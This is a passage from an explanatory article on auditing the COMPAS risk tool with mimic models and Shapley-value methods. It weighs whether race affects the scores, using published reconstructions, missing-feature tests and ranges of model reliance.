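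Ordinary Shapley values couldn't distinguish the two cases, because the trained models used gender, department and test score in both. When Frye and colleagues revealed the department before gender, gender's contribution vanished in the first dataset but not in the second. This showed that gender affected admissions in the second dataset other than through the choice of department. It couldn't show that the referrals were responsible, because they weren't in the data.

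Frye and colleagues computed asymmetric Shapley values for an income model on census data, placing age, sex, race and native country before features such as marital status and occupation. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict many of the later features.

*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) also uses a causal method by Heskes and colleagues, which fills in missing features with the values they would have if someone had set the known features by intervention. Suppose a model uses only race, f = 0.7 − 0.1A, in the same population as before. The conditional method gives many priors a contribution of −0.005, because people with many priors are more likely to have A = 1. The causal method gives many priors a contribution of zero, because changing someone's record wouldn't change their race.

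Both causal approaches require assumptions that the data can't confirm. Frye and colleagues warn that assuming incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefit of their method. Researchers also dispute whether race can be a cause in the required sense. Mase and colleagues cite the statistical maxim "no causation without manipulation", under which nobody can estimate the effect of something that can't be changed, such as a person's ancestry. The computer scientist Judea Pearl rejects the maxim because it would imply that the moon doesn't cause tides.

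### Choosing whom to compare

Watson argues that no way of filling in missing features is best for every purpose, and that the comparison group should also depend on who wants the explanation. Ordinary SHAP compares a defendant with everyone in the background data, but a young defendant with a high score may want to know why other young people with a record scored lower. Watson's "rational Shapley values" use the comparison group expected to be most useful for the person's decision.

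To test this on the COMPAS data, Watson trained a random forest to predict the tool's scores for violent reoffending from age, priors, type of charge, race and sex. The analysis explains that forest, not COMPAS itself. Because race was one of the forest's inputs, even the hybrid method could give race a contribution.

Watson examined the 264 defendants with the highest predicted scores, 94 per cent of whom were Black, and compared them with 356 defendants aged 33 or under who had at least one prior but whose predicted scores were in the lower half. Of this comparison group, 48 per cent were Black. With the hybrid method, which Watson considers best for this kind of audit, the gap between the contributions of race for Black and White defendants was significantly larger than when the comparison was with the whole dataset (t = 3.874, p < 0.001). With the conditional and causal methods, age and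 priors dominated the explanations instead.

In an additive model, changing the comparison group would leave this gap unchanged, so the result suggests that the effect of race in the forest depends on age or priors. But only about 16 of the 264 high scorers were not Black, so if Watson calculated the gap among the high scorers, it is based on very few White defendants. The t-statistic also doesn't show the size of the gap in score points.

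Watson illustrates the benefit with a 21-year-old Black defendant who has one prior and is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. Suing is worth 5 units to him if the tool is biased and −1 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile if he thinks the probability of bias is above one in six. Suing is worthwhile under both the ordinary and the rational Shapley values. Watson prefers the rational ones because they give stronger evidence of bias, which raises the expected benefit of suing.

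This reasoning may suit a claimant but is risky for an audit. Someone who tries several comparison groups and keeps the one with the largest racial gap will tend to find bias even when the differences between groups are due to chance. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the comparison group before calculating any contributions.

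## Does the audit describe COMPAS or the model built to imitate it?

The audit describes the mimic directly. It describes COMPAS only if the mimic reproduces COMPAS's scores by using the same information in the same way. This is doubtful because the mimic takes race as an input, while COMPAS has no race item. The public data also lack most of the questionnaire answers that COMPAS uses, so the mimic may be using race in place of those answers.

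### Race as a substitute for missing answers

Rudin and colleagues compared the COMPAS documentation with the data they could assemble from ProPublica and the Broward County clerk's office. COMPAS has separate scores for general and violent reoffending, which use different groups of questionnaire items.

| Group of items | Items available | Score that uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
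| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |
| Work and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |

The general score therefore draws on 26 items besides age, and only 4 of them were available. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk assessment has only six inputs, and most of the 137 questionnaire items measure offenders' needs instead of predicting risk. The company probably counts a group of items as one input.

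An invented tool shows what missing answers can do to a mimic. It scores people by whether they have many priors (P) and whether they are out of work (J):

f = 0.9 − 0.3P − 0.25J

Race is not an input. Suppose that the two racial groups are the same size and have equally long records, but 70 per cent of group A = 1 and 30 per cent of group A = 0 are out of work, whatever their record. The auditor's file lists race and priors but not employment. The most accurate mimic predicts the average score for each combination of race and priors:

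| | Few priors | Many priors |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.825 | 0.525 |
| A = 1 | 0.725 | 0.425 |

This mimic subtracts 0.10 for A = 1. Race contributes +0.05 in one group and −0.05 in the other, and the Wasserstein distance between the groups is 0.10, as in the COMPAS audit. If the file included employment, the mimic could reproduce the tool exactly, and race would contribute nothing.

Neither shuffled nor resampled race can reveal the problem, because race carries information about employment that priors lack.

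### Where mimics have worked

Tan and colleagues tested their approach on two scores whose inputs were known. The first estimated the chance that someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It added 3 points if the officer saw a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the person's clothing. They trained the mimic on 126,457 scored stops with 40 features each. It recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features a weight of zero.

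The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. The published data had 16 features, but the police said their score used only eight. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic all 16, and it assigned no importance to the eight unused features, which included race and sex. A separate model that predicted actual shootings gave those eight features some weight, so they carried information that the police could have used.

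These tests show that a mimic doesn't necessarily assign an effect to race just because race predicts the outcome. But in both tests the data included all the features that the score used, which isn't true of the COMPAS data.

### How closely mimics reproduce COMPAS

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, says that a common way to test a mimic's fidelity is to compare its outputs with the black box's. Tan and colleagues did this using the root mean squared error. The table gives the lowest error among their four types of mimic for each score. Lending Club is an online lender that rates its loans by risk.

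| Score | Scale | Lowest error | Error as a share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York stops | 0 to 5 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Chicago police | 0 to 500 | 14.0 | 3% |
| Lending Club | 2 to 36 | 2.48 | 7% |
| COMPAS | 1 to 10 | 2.00 | 22% |

An error of 2 points is large on a 10-point scale. If all ten scores were equally common, guessing 5.5 for every defendant would give an error of 2.87, and a mimic with an error of 2 would leave nearly half of the variation in the scores unexplained.

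Imitating COMPAS with a more flexible model barely reduced the error, from 2.11 for a linear model to 2.02 for a random forest. The amount of data also made little difference. When Tan and colleagues added about 3,000 people who had COMPAS scores but no recorded outcomes, the error fell from 2.0 to 1.98. When they trained on only 1,000 people, it rose to just 2.1. They concluded that missing features were a bigger problem than sample size.

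Mistakes in the scores could also limit how accurately a model can imitate COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues found a person with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible score for violent reoffending. They suspect that staff entered some records incorrectly or left them out, but they can't check this without the COMPAS formula.

Auditors can imitate a model much more closely when they can choose its inputs and see how each one changes the output, which outsiders can't do with COMPAS. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 medical risk models in this way and wrote a mimic of each. On average, the mimics explained 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' log-odds, and the lowest average for any one model was 92.3 per cent.

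### The missing-feature test

Tan and colleagues also devised a test of whether a file lacks important features. It trains two models on the same file, the mimic and an outcome model that predicts whether people reoffend. Suppose that COMPAS raises the scores of people who are out of work, that these people do reoffend more often, and that the file doesn't record employment. Both models' predictions will then tend to be too low for these people, so the two models' errors will be positively correlated.

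For COMPAS, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, the intervals included zero or came within 0.01 of it. The test therefore suggests that ProPublica's file lacks features that COMPAS uses and that help predict reoffending.

The correlation between the mimic's errors and the outcome model's errors can be only 0.10 even when a missing answer matters a great deal to the mimic. Suppose everyone appears to have a 50 per cent chance of reoffending, but one missing answer would change this to 45 per cent for half of them and 55 per cent for the rest. Suppose also that this answer accounts for all of the mimic's error. The correlation between the two models' signed errors would still be only 0.10, because most of the outcome model's error comes from the unpredictability of individual behaviour.

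The test can miss a feature that COMPAS uses but that doesn't predict reoffending, because leaving it out would add errors only to the mimic, not to the outcome model. The test also can't identify the missing features or show whether they are related to race. A positive result could occur even if no features are missing, since two models of the same type may both fail to capture the same pattern in the recorded features. That is less likely for COMPAS, because different types of mimic had almost the same error.

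### Accurate scores for the wrong reasons

A mimic that predicts COMPAS scores well can still be wrong about how much each input contributes to them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) tested for a similar gap between eleven language models that answered true-or-false questions about short texts. It compared each pair of models on their confidence in each answer and on how much that confidence changed when a sentence was deleted from the text. The median squared correlation was 0.72 for confidence and 0.45 for the effects of deletion, and every pair agreed less on the effects of deletion. These models weren't trained to imitate one another, so the figures don't carry over to a COMPAS mimic, but the distinction between matching scores and matching contributions still applies.

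*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) reports a similar result for a mimic of a text classifier. The mimic's scores closely matched the classifier's after a few hundred queries, but its estimate of the difference in accuracy between groups matched only after roughly 500 to 750 queries. An auditor who stopped when the scores closely matched could have reported the wrong group difference.

For the same reason, the AUC of 0.83 that Jain and colleagues report for their COMPAS mimic doesn't show whether the contribution of race is correct.

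### Reconstructing the COMPAS formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover parts of the COMPAS formula itself. They started with age, because the documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum in which only current age and age at first arrest can lower the result. A person with no criminal history and the least risky answers should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the data include such people at most ages, plotting the lowest raw score at each age shows the effect of age alone.

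A weighted sum would make that lower edge a straight line, but it was curved. The general score fell by 0.056 points per year of age up to about 33, by 0.033 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The company replied that the formula in its guide for practitioners was an informal description. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS may transform age.

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, also found that age matters most. In their partial reconstruction, age alone explained almost 60 per cent of the variation in the score for violent reoffending, far more than criminal history, sex or race did.

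The shape of the age effect matters when estimating the effect of race because Black defendants in Broward County are younger than White defendants, with median ages of 27 and 33 according to Rudin and colleagues. ProPublica's regression grouped defendants into three broad age bands. If Black defendants were two years younger than White defendants within a band, the curve for people under 33 would give them raw scores about 0.11 higher, and the regression could attribute that difference to race. This objection is weaker against a boosted-tree mimic, which can learn a curved age effect if exact age is among its inputs.

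Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from everyone's raw score and tried to predict the remainder from age and criminal history, with and without race. They reasoned that the missing answers on work, education and drug use were probably correlated with race, so adding race should improve the predictions if those answers had a large effect on the score.

| Error in predicting the remainder of the general score | Without race | With race |
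|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

For every model that used race, another was almost as accurate without it. Rudin and colleagues therefore hypothesized that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

Their argument assumes that the score is a sum of separate effects, that the questionnaire items never lower it, and that the data include people with the least risky answers at most ages. They couldn't check the last assumption for work, education or drug use. They also warn that their criminal history data may differ from what the county entered into COMPAS. The company told them that COMPAS counts arrests, but they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the score's dependence on criminal history became somewhat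 clearer.

### How much a small change in error can hide

A small improvement in average error doesn't rule out a sizeable difference between groups. Suppose race adds the same amount, c, to the remainder for every Black defendant and is unrelated to the model's other features. If p is the share of Black defendants, including race lowers the mean squared error by

c² × p(1 − p)

With boosted trees, the squared error fell from 0.521² to 0.506², a drop of 0.0154. If 60 per cent of the defendants were Black and the rest White, c would be √(0.0154/0.24), or about 0.25 points. The other three types of model give values between 0.20 and 0.23. For someone under 33, being about four and a half years younger changes the raw score by 0.25 points.

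This is a rough calculation, and part of the drop may be due to chance. But race is correlated with the other features in Broward County, so the same drop implies a larger effect. Rudin and colleagues' figures are therefore compatible with a racial difference large enough to matter to defendants. They show that race explains little of the variation among individuals, most of which lies within each racial group.

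### The range of equally good models

If models with and without race fit almost equally well, the result for any one mimic depends partly on which model the auditor happened to train. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting the whole range instead. They first define how much a model relies on a feature:

reliance = error after scrambling the feature / original error

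A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the model's error, and a reliance of 2 means that scrambling it doubles the error. The auditor trains a reference model and chooses how much more error than that model's to tolerate. The range runs from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models of a given type that stay within that tolerance.

Such a range can be wide, as the invented tool at the start of this section shows. Its best mimic subtracts 0.10 for A = 1 and has a mean squared error of 0.0131. If the auditor accepted any mimic with an error up to 10 per cent higher, the amount subtracted could be anything from about 0.03 to 0.17. The Wasserstein distance between the groups would vary over the same range.

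Fisher and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, using data on 3,373 Black and White defendants. They considered models that allow for curved effects and interactions, and accepted those with up to about 10 per cent more squared error than the reference model.

| Features scrambled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range among good models | 95% interval for the range |
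|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

A model could predict the COMPAS scores well without race or sex, but in the model that relied on them most, scrambling both raised the error by 56 per cent. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, and a smaller one than age and criminal history. They give no separate range for race, so we can't tell how much of the 56 per cent comes from sex.

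Applying the range to COMPAS requires assuming that at least one of the good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. Nobody can check this assumption without the COMPAS formula. In simulations, the intervals remained reliable when the chosen type of model was moderately wrong, but failed when it was further from the truth.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) uses a related method to argue that ProPublica's regression didn't justify ProPublica's conclusion, because other models might explain COMPAS without race. It found good models that didn't rely on race, and race tended to matter only in models where criminal history did not. But those models predicted reoffending, not COMPAS scores, so they don't show whether a model imitating COMPAS would have to rely on race.

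Jain and colleagues report contributions from one mimic model. The range of distances across many mimics with similar errors would show how much their result depends on the choice of mimic.

### Two different claims about race

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that COMPAS uses race, meaning that its formula would produce a different score if staff changed only a defendant's recorded race. In this literal sense the claim is false, because the questionnaire has no race item, and it remains false even if a model built to imitate COMPAS includes a race term.

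The second claim is that COMPAS scores differ by race among people with the same recorded features. This can be true even if the formula ignores race. In the invented example, the two groups' scores differ by 0.10 on average among people with the same number of priors, but don't differ among people who match on both priors and employment.

Tan and colleagues argue for including race in the mimic because, without it, any bias would be spread across correlated features and harder to find. Their own COMPAS mimic gave Black defendants a higher risk, and White defendants a lower one, than their model of actual outcomes did. The mimic allowed for a curved effect of age, so ProPublica's broad age bands can't explain the difference. Tan and colleagues caution that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

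The evidence for the second claim is fairly strong. ProPublica, Tan and colleagues, and Jain and colleagues all found a difference in the same direction, although they all used data from the same county. Rudin and colleagues reproduced ProPublica's large race coefficient but disputed what it meant. The size of the difference is less certain because it depends on how the model treats age and which features the file contains.

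Given this distinction, an auditor can accurately say that, among people with similar recorded features, COMPAS gave low scores to Black defendants less often than to White defendants. It would be inaccurate to say that "race lowered this defendant's chance of a low COMPAS score by four percentage points", because COMPAS doesn't perform that calculation.

An agency that holds the questionnaire answers could add them to the mimic to investigate the cause. If the race term disappeared, those answers would account for the difference. The agency would then have to decide whether they belong in a risk score. One of them records how hard the defendant finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage.
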